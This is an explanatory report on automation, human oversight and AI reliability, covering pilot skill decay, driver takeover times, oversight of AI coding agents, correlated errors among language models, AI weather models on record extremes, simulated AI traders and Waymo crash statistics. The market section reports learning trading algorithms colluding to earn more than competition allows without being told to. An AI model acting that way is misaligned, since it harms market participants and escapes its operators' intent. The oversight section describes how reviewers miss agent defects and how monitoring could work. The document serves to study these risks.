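In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew with and without the autopilot, the display that tells pilots how to steer, and the computer that handles navigation. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally announces instrument faults, then introduced such faults.

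The pilots could still fly by hand. With neither the autopilot nor the steering display, they missed only one of 48 course assignments during arrival. They did much worse on thinking tasks that the automation usually performed for them.

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Navigate to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
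| Identify the point for abandoning a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with one faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings are false | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without error. In the altimeter test, all 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but 12 still followed the faulty instrument away from their assigned altitude. The pilots therefore found it much easier to notice a failure than to work out what it meant. Partial automation could also be worse than none. In the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, pilots who steered by hand but kept the automatic throttle and the steering display missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves.

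Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% with it off. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). This fits the idea that people keep their skills if they follow along with the automation, though pilots who find navigation hard might also be more likely to stop following.

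The experiment tested each pilot once, with no earlier score and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. The copilot was also told not to volunteer help, although a real copilot would. The best evidence that skills decay is a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe. Pilots trained to proficiency and were tested again after four months without flying. Their well-learned hand-eye skills lasted, but skills such as recalling procedures and keeping track of position had deteriorated significantly.

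Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% of 648 patients. That is a large fall, and the doctors were experienced. But the study did not assign patients or doctors at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, also nearly doubled, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more even if they had lost no skill. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. A change in attention may be more likely, with doctors searching less actively once they are used to AI prompts.

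### More help, harder recovery

If automation makes normal work better and recovery worse, more automation should strengthen both effects. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis divided tasks into collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given step or took on later ones.

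The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how closely performance followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average for routine work was +0.51, so more automation usually meant better performance. The average was −0.34 when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. In six experiments that compared systems offering only information with systems that also helped to choose the action, the figures were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. People who still choose each action may keep better track of the situation than people who approve a choice.

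These figures show how consistently the effect went in one direction, not how large it was. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, most of them used students, and the analysts looked for the boundary between information and action after seeing the overall results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a laboratory experiment that points to a different boundary. Participants recovered worse when the machine had been carrying out the actions, and they were more aware of the situation when it had been making the choices.

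In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator of their control room and did not find the effect. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, and their performance after a failure did not suffer. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the effect. The disagreement matters for hospitals, banks and railways because their staff resemble the nuclear crews more than they resemble students. But licensed crews also train regularly for emergencies, and a service that automates to save money may cut that training.

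Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it doesn't show that less automation is better. Suppose, in an invented example, that a heavily automated desk makes errors on 1% of routine tasks and 30% of tasks during a breakdown, while a lightly automated desk makes errors on 2% and 10%. The heavily automated desk makes fewer errors overall unless more than about 5% of its tasks arrive during breakdowns. But its errors are more concentrated in breakdowns, when customers may have no alternative.

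### The seconds before a driver takes over

Cars that drive themselves only part of the time need a person to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a hazard. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in that time. The averages for different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

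Several comparisons within experiments help to explain the range:

- Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds.
- A sound or a vibration was 1.41 seconds faster than a warning that was only visual, though few experiments tested this.
- Drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over.
- Drivers with more time available took 1.35 seconds longer.

Drivers with longer time budgets may take over more slowly because they use the extra time to look around. Liang (2025), citing the meta-analysis, links longer time budgets to better takeovers as well as slower ones, so a short takeover time is not always a good sign. The improvement on the second attempt is a bigger problem for anyone using these experiments to set a safe limit. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for two years is facing a first takeover, so averages that include repeat attempts will be too optimistic.

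Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that average takeover times don't show how slow some drivers are, and that collisions happen among the slowest. As a hypothetical example, suppose that takeover times average 2.7 seconds, with the long tail typical of reaction times, and that the car gives 7 seconds' notice. About one driver in 440 would take over too late if the standard deviation were 1 second, but about one in 55 would if it were 1.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower averages also had much more variation (a correlation of 0.82), so a distracting task probably slows the slowest drivers most.

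Nearly all of these experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. They also measured how soon drivers acted but not whether they acted correctly, so the pilots who saw that the altimeter was wrong and followed it anyway would have scored well.

### People who oversee AI

Recent experiments study software that gives advice or does a whole task itself, rather than autopilots. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI coding agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, errors that produced no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence hardly changed from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. When something visibly broke, they sometimes checked more carefully, but this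 did not always last.

This differs from the complacency in the 1993 study, whose participants caught failures well when they had nothing else to do. The people overseeing the agent were already trying to check its work, so giving them fewer other duties would help only if they also knew what to look for. An employer that measured oversight by clicks, tests or minutes spent on review would have recorded theirs as diligent.

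Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes READY, a method for measuring how much human review a system needs to reach a reliability target. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 tasks an hour, that is a difference of 96 reviews an hour. A likely reason is that the second system gives better signs of which answers are doubtful. If an outage elsewhere doubles the workload, the system that needs more review will run out of reviewers first.

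Control-room experiments show benefits from AI advice. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI recommendations and some without. The AI improved performance and reduced workload. Its effect on awareness is unclear, because the abstract reports an increase while the introduction warns of a possible reduction and of over-reliance. A related experiment, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, also found better performance and lower workload, but awareness was at risk as operators became dependent on the advice. Participants in these experiments tend to be beginners. Most of the 92 participants in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which simulates a similar plant, were master's students, and the average age was 25. Beginners may gain the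 most from advice and have the least experience to fall back on without it. Comparing people who have working advice with people who have none also can't show what happens when people lose advice they have relied on for a year.

People who know a tool well can work around its faults. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, found that they worked safely with tools that were not completely dependable. The controllers knew in which situations they could trust each tool, had workarounds for the others, and passed this knowledge on to colleagues. They had learned it through daily experience with tools whose faults recur. If a tool used a learned model that changed with every update, such knowledge could be out of date before it spread around the control room.

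Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. In a simplified example, a reviewer values the effort of a careful check at $1, and the employer can reward only the errors that reviewers catch. If one output in 100 is wrong, the reward for each error caught must be at least $100 to make checking worthwhile. If one in 10,000 is wrong, it must be at least $10,000, which few employers would offer.

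### What reduces the harm

Practice helps most with actions that people already know they will need. Drivers took over a second faster if they had done so once before. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that is impossible. The pilots' hand-flying held up with little practice, which suggests concentrating on navigation and diagnosis instead. But diagnosis is hard to rehearse. Pilots who said that they sometimes practised puzzling instrument faults did no better in the simulator than those who didn't, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few faults. No instructor can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. Drills can test whether a whole organisation can still work manually.

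Adaptive automation shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, describe it as a way to keep the benefits of automation with fewer of its drawbacks. In the 1993 experiment, people caught more failures when reliability kept changing, which supports a related idea but does not show that handing tasks back and forth works in a real control room. In early experiments that Bainbridge reviewed, an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulation and worsened it in a simple one-control task. This is a reason to give people help when they are busy and withdraw it when they are not. However, people need time to switch from watching to controlling, and must always know which tasks are theirs. They may also do the opposite of what the designer expects. In one study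 that Bainbridge cites, operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an AI agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Planted errors would also ease the motivation problem. If one output in 100 contains one, the reward per catch can go back to about $100. Bainbridge objected to an older form of this idea, arguing that operators stop trusting a machine that fails more often. That objection is weaker if reviewers know that some errors are planted and learn which ones afterwards. Even so, reviewers may get good at finding planted errors without getting better at finding silent defects that nobody knew how to plant.

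Apart from simple alarms, better displays have the least certain support. Drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster on average with a takeover warning than without one. Showing how uncertain the machine is should in principle direct people's attention to the right cases, but it can't help with errors the machine makes with high confidence. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that clearer displays of what the automation was doing reduced the lumberjack effect, though it had too few experiments to rule this out. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests a different kind of display, which would help people recognise when the evidence they see can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. For a coding agent, that might mean listing what the tests did not cover.

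The meta-analysis points to a more basic choice, letting the machine gather and analyse information while people still choose at least some of the actions. This probably helps recovery more than any display does, but it loses some of the speed and accuracy that were the reason to automate.

### When no person could do the job

All these experiments concern tasks that a person can do, given enough skill and time, but much automation now does things that nobody could do by hand, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds or screening every card payment in a country for fraud. Bainbridge had already argued that if a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. She also argued that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

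When work is too large for people to take over, rather than too fast, keeping up manual skills solves only part of the problem, because even a perfectly skilled fallback team can be too small. The experiments on noticing and diagnosing problems remain relevant, because somebody still has to decide when to stop the system, which tasks come first and when it is safe to restart. The results on hand-flying and takeover times matter less, except where one person can take control of one machine. They are a poor guide to the work of remote staff who help many driverless cars at once.

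Some operators may use a second AI system as the backup, or to monitor the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests "guardian agents" that would alert people when their oversight is getting worse. Software doesn't get bored after half an hour or forget a procedure for lack of practice, so two of Bainbridge's main concerns don't apply to it. But an idle backup can still become outdated as conditions change, and somebody has to notice if the guardian stops working, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarms in 1983. The experiments on people can't show whether an AI backup would make the same mistake as the system it replaces.

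## Experiments on AI systems in rare and shared conditions

A backup helps only when the main system fails and the backup works. Experiments can measure how often two systems fail in the same cases, and engineers first did this with human-written programs.

### Do separate systems make separate mistakes?

In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several programmers write the same program from one specification and the computer uses the majority's output. If their mistakes are unrelated, two programs out of three will almost never fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports a large test of that assumption. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs that decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200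 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million cases.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 of the million cases. At those rates, independent programs would have produced about 127 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. From the published counts one can work out what a backup would have been worth, averaged over every possible pair and trio of programs:

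| Failures per million cases | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| One program alone | 702 | 702 |
| Both of two programs | 0.4 | 13 |
| At least two of three programs | 1.1 | 37 |

A vote among three programs still cut failures about 19-fold, but the cut would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. In the beta-factor model's terms, a program shared only about 2% of its failures with any one other program, yet this made joint failures 36 times as common as they would be if failures were independent.

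Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programs from both universities had the shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem trip up most people, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Defenders of the method replied that a stricter development process could restore independence. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes.

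The main objection to N-version programming used to be its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with the method again. Whether it works now depends partly on how similar the models' mistakes are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when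 they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues (2025) used another method and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An operator who bought one to check the other would have had two suppliers, but comparing the models' answers would have revealed almost none of the errors on those questions.

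The 60% figure needs some care because the 33% baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting. Exam writers often include one meant to tempt, and people would converge on it too. The leaderboards have no human comparison, so they can't show that models are more alike than the clerks they replace. For creative tasks, though, Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. The 60% figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't measure how often that happens, which an operator also needs to know.

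In an invented example, a model gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and a second model, also wrong on 100, checks it by answering the same tasks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 tasks and give the same wrong answer on about 3, so the check misses about 3 errors. But if hard tasks are hard for both models, they might both be wrong on 40 tasks and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, so the check misses 24 errors. The checker is still useful because it flags the other 76 errors, along with 60 correct answers, and staff have to review only 136 tasks instead of 1,000. But a safety case that assumed independent errors would greatly underestimate how many the check misses.

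It also matters how the operator handles a disagreement between systems. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs differed. That design only has to detect an error, which is easier than deciding which program is right. Asking a model to grade another model's work is riskier. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges marked the mistakes they shared as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. An operator who uses an older, trusted model to supervise a newer one should therefore expect some false alarms about answers that are better than the older model's.

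Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If firms ranked applicants at random, the figure would be 0.3%. This comparison overstates the harm, because the firms were all hiring for the same job and 20 perfect recruiters would all reject the same three-quarters of applicants. Still, it shows that 20 firms using randomly chosen models give a rejected applicant far fewer than 20 separate chances.

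How well a replacement system works depends on why the first one stopped. If a data centre fails, a second model with the same weaknesses as the first can keep most of the service going, because most tasks are ordinary. But if staff switched the first model off because it was mishandling an unusual situation, that second model may well mishandle it too.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

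Weather forecasting is a good place to study how AI systems handle unusual situations, because there are decades of records and well-tested physics-based models to compare them with. Physics-based models calculate the next state of the atmosphere from equations. Learned models predict it from patterns in past weather, so they should be weakest when the weather has no precedent.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made strong cyclones new to FourCastNet, a learned weather model, by removing them from its training data. They retrained the model on five versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015. One version left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly every moment with a cyclone of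 Category 3 or above. Another version left out the same amount of data, picked at random from calmer moments, to check whether a shorter record alone would affect the forecasts. They trained five models on each version and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Full record | Storms intensify fairly realistically, though somewhat too weakly |
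| A quarter removed at random | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin | Storms in that basin intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken. Sun and colleagues point out that people relying on such a forecast would expect a moderate Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming, and nothing would alert them to the error. All versions of the model were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and weak cyclones. The version trained without strong cyclones also predicted storm tracks about as well as the full model, so a forecasting office that judged it on routine scores would have approved it.

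The last row of the table shows a more encouraging result. The model could apply what it had learned from strong storms in one ocean to another, even though its inputs implicitly encode the region. It couldn't generalize in the same way from strong storms at higher latitudes, which were still in its training data and have equally low pressure but are driven by different physics. An event that is new to one region therefore seems less dangerous than one that is new to the whole world, provided that something physically similar has happened elsewhere. The record rain in Dubai in 2024, which the learned model GraphCast predicted well, fits this pattern. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the case in detail.

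Storms can also be unusual in their paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather, another learned model, predicted the tracks of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

The removal experiment is harsher than real life, because forecasters' models do train on Category 5 storms. In practice, forecasters need to know how the models perform when the weather goes somewhat beyond the record, as it often does in a warming climate.

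### The argument over record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for moments in 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record for the month. For 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid square and time separately. They compared AI models with HRES, the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models mostly beat HRES across all weather, but HRES beat every AI model on the records at almost every forecast length.

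The learned weather models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if that record limited their forecasts. The models also tended to miss the same events, perhaps because they had trained on the same data. Language models share errors in a similar way.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the April 2026 comparison was unfair. The AI models in the April study each gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, which a model does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 70% chance of 38°C and a 30% chance of 42°C. The average is 39.2°C,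 so the model forecasts no record despite the 30% chance of one. HRES runs a single physical simulation, which can produce 42°C.

The remedy is to compare ensembles, which are sets of perhaps 50 forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two machine-learning ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction, because weather services seldom use raw output.

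| | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in predicting whether a heat record would fall, three days ahead | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The learned models do better than the physics-based ones on this test, including on records. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London exceeded every physics-based forecast made 12 and 36 hours earlier. A simple correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's complete misses (second row of the table), but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

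Which temperatures count as records depends on the map of past conditions used. Weather centres make these maps by combining observations, and two widely used ones disagree. For 2022, one contains 795,818 heat records and the other 622,799, with only 317,268 in common. The learned models did clearly better on the first map, which they had been tuned to, but results on the second were mixed. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where the learned models again did better, but by a smaller margin. They still missed about half of the station records completely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

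The October result probably overturns the April one for heat, at least for services that use ensembles. It covers one year and only temperature, so the April findings on cold and wind have no similar answer yet. The averaging argument may not explain everything. Zhang and colleagues shifted each model's forecasts up and down to see whether a different warning threshold would let the learned models match HRES, but HRES still performed better. Newer models may also be better overall, as well as better matched to the test. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation. A flood gate or heat plan that reacts to a single learned forecast would still be subject to the soft ceiling.

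Two other studies from 2026 had similar results for cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned and physics-based ensembles on 178 storms. On the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored for location, the best learned ensemble placed the storm more accurately in about 90% of cases, but it still underestimated peak winds. The study scored only storms that occurred, so it didn't measure false alarms.

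The weak winds may come largely from the training data, which divide the world into squares about 28 km wide and blur the core of a storm. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training of a Google model. In tests on storms from 2023 to 2025, the resulting model forecast intensity more accurately than a specialised physics-based hurricane model. This suggests that developers can fix at least some weaknesses in extreme conditions once somebody has measured them.

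Weather services still need the physics-based system. Most learned models need a starting picture of the atmosphere, and Wessel and colleagues note that they usually get it from that system. A weather service that closed the old system to save money would lose its fallback and also cut off the new model's input. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both in parallel. Doing so can also make forecasts more accurate, since Alet and colleagues found that adding their model to the weighted average of models that forecasters consult improved the average substantially.

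### AI traders in simulated markets

Researchers have to study AI traders together because each trader's decision changes the price that the next one faces, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the storm.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment on herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders act one at a time. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time, then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A computer adjusts the price after each trade. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran the original experiment in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee gave four language models closely matching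 instructions.

The models followed their private signals more often than the professionals did. In the basic version, they did so in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a second version, where the price reacted more slowly, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models ignored their signals and traded one way regardless in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd, which would tend to deflate a bubble. Hansen and Lee also cite experiments by Henning and colleagues in which language models priced assets close to their true value.

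The models resisted the crowd partly because they mistakenly treated other people's trades as if they carried no information, which is the opposite of a herd's mistake. In the basic version, the price after two purchases is 84. A trader who then gets a good signal should value the asset at 93, because all three signals have been good, and should buy. Many of the models valued it at 70, using only their own signal, and would have sold.

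That mistake costs money, so a firm would try to correct it. Hansen and Lee tried to do so by telling the models when following the crowd was profitable. In the slow-price version, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. They still herded less often than would have been profitable. But the calm behaviour came from untuned models, and competition would push firms away from it. This kind of herding can make prices more accurate, but it can also speed up price swings and forced sales, so more profitable traders don't necessarily make a market more stable.

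Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals, which were originally white for good news and blue for bad. Using green for good and red for bad made little difference. When they reversed those two colours, so that red meant good news, the models bought on bad news and sold on good news in a quarter of all decisions, even though the instructions clearly stated what each colour meant. Nearly all of those errors came from one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model from the same company, behaved as before.

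The average of a quarter doesn't show how many firms use the model that failed, which is what would matter in a market. The main experiment can't capture the risk from shared models because it gives each trader a separate signal. Real trading firms may feed the same news to the same model, and then every copy could follow its "private" information and still sell at the same moment. Hansen and Lee say that they are not modelling a realistic market and that shared models are outside their study. Liu, commenting on the work in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, notes that it is unclear from theory whether AI increases or reduces herding or instability.

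Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which algorithms that learn by trial and error traded on private information. According to Hansen and Lee, the algorithms coordinated their trades and earned more than competition would allow, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. Dou and colleagues identify two routes to this outcome. In one, the algorithms learn to hold back and to punish a price move that suggests a rival has traded too aggressively. In the other, an algorithm loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck and drops the strategy before it can learn that the strategy is usually profitable. If all the algorithms do this, they all end up trading cautiously.

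Collusion of this kind makes prices less informative every day, even if it never causes a crash. Its effect when markets fall sharply is harder to predict, since traders who have learned to hold back might dampen a panic or leave too few buyers.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, puts the two types of AI in a simulated run on an investment fund. Investors who leave early can hurt those who stay, so each has to guess what the others will do. The different types of AI produced systematically different outcomes. Investors that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, coordinated well, which helps stability when it keeps them in the fund. But they withdrew too much when there was a risk of default.

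A small invented calculation shows how that can happen. A Q-learner keeps a score for each action and, in the simplest case, updates it like this:

$$\text{new score} = 0.9 \times \text{old score} + 0.1 \times \text{latest result}$$

Suppose withdrawing always earns 1. Staying earns 3 in most periods but loses 50 when a default occurs, in one period out of 50, so it earns 1.94 on average and is the better choice. After a long quiet spell, the algorithm's score for staying is close to 3. A default then lowers it to 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 50 = −2.3. The algorithm now withdraws, and it won't discover that staying is profitable again unless it sometimes tries staying. A thousand copies that went through the same default would all withdraw together. People overreact to losses too, but they have different memories, and they can read that the danger has passed.

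### How long the results last

Findings about AI systems can go out of date quickly. In the colour experiment, one model failed completely, its successor passed, and newer models have since replaced both. The weather dispute changed direction within six months. A bank or weather service that relied on either early result would now be worrying about the wrong weakness, and a favourable result could be just as misleading after the supplier's next update.

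These tests can be repeated after a model is updated, when the earlier results may no longer hold. Anyone with access to a trading model can easily reverse its signals again. Withholding the strongest storms is harder because it means retraining the model from scratch, and Sun and colleagues had the resources to do it for only one. This is the most informative test, but only the developer can run it on a private model, and Physics World reports Zhang's concern that some of the latest weather models are not publicly available.

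Findings about why systems fail probably stay valid longer than findings about how often they fail. Programmers in the 1980s made similar mistakes to one another on the hard parts of a problem, and so did language models in 2025, though for quite different reasons. More accurate models tended to share a larger proportion of their errors, which suggests that newer models will make fewer mistakes, with a larger share common to all of them. Nobody has shown that this trend continues in the models now in use. If it does, a second opinion from another model will become less useful as models improve.

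Another limit of simulated markets is that the researcher decides what can go wrong. In the herding experiment, nobody trades with borrowed money, runs out of cash or loses a data feed, and only one trader acts at a time. Language models may have read about classic economics experiments during training, which could make them behave better in a copy of one than in a real market. These simulations are good for finding a mechanism, such as the Q-learner's overreaction to a single loss, but not for estimating how often it will operate once people, regulators and other firms' software can respond.

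## Records of everyday operation

The best evidence that automation makes services more reliable is in records of how they perform with real users, but nearly all of it comes from ordinary days.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

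| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals include random variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human crash rate, so the real uncertainty is greater.

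Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes, because when two cars collide, the mileage total includes both drivers' miles. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. It also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes per mile. Both the human and Waymo rates include crashes regardless of fault.

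The improvement varies greatly by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end collisions have fallen least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Careful driving does much more to keep a car from hitting the one in front than to keep it from being hit from behind.

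The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the interval for the second figure just includes no difference. The study had too few crashes with cyclists to compare rates, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human one.

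The two benchmarks for human drivers can differ a lot. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The lower figure covers the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, and is not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, about half the lower benchmark, so it does better than human drivers on either measure, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on which one is used.

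### Objections to the crash comparison

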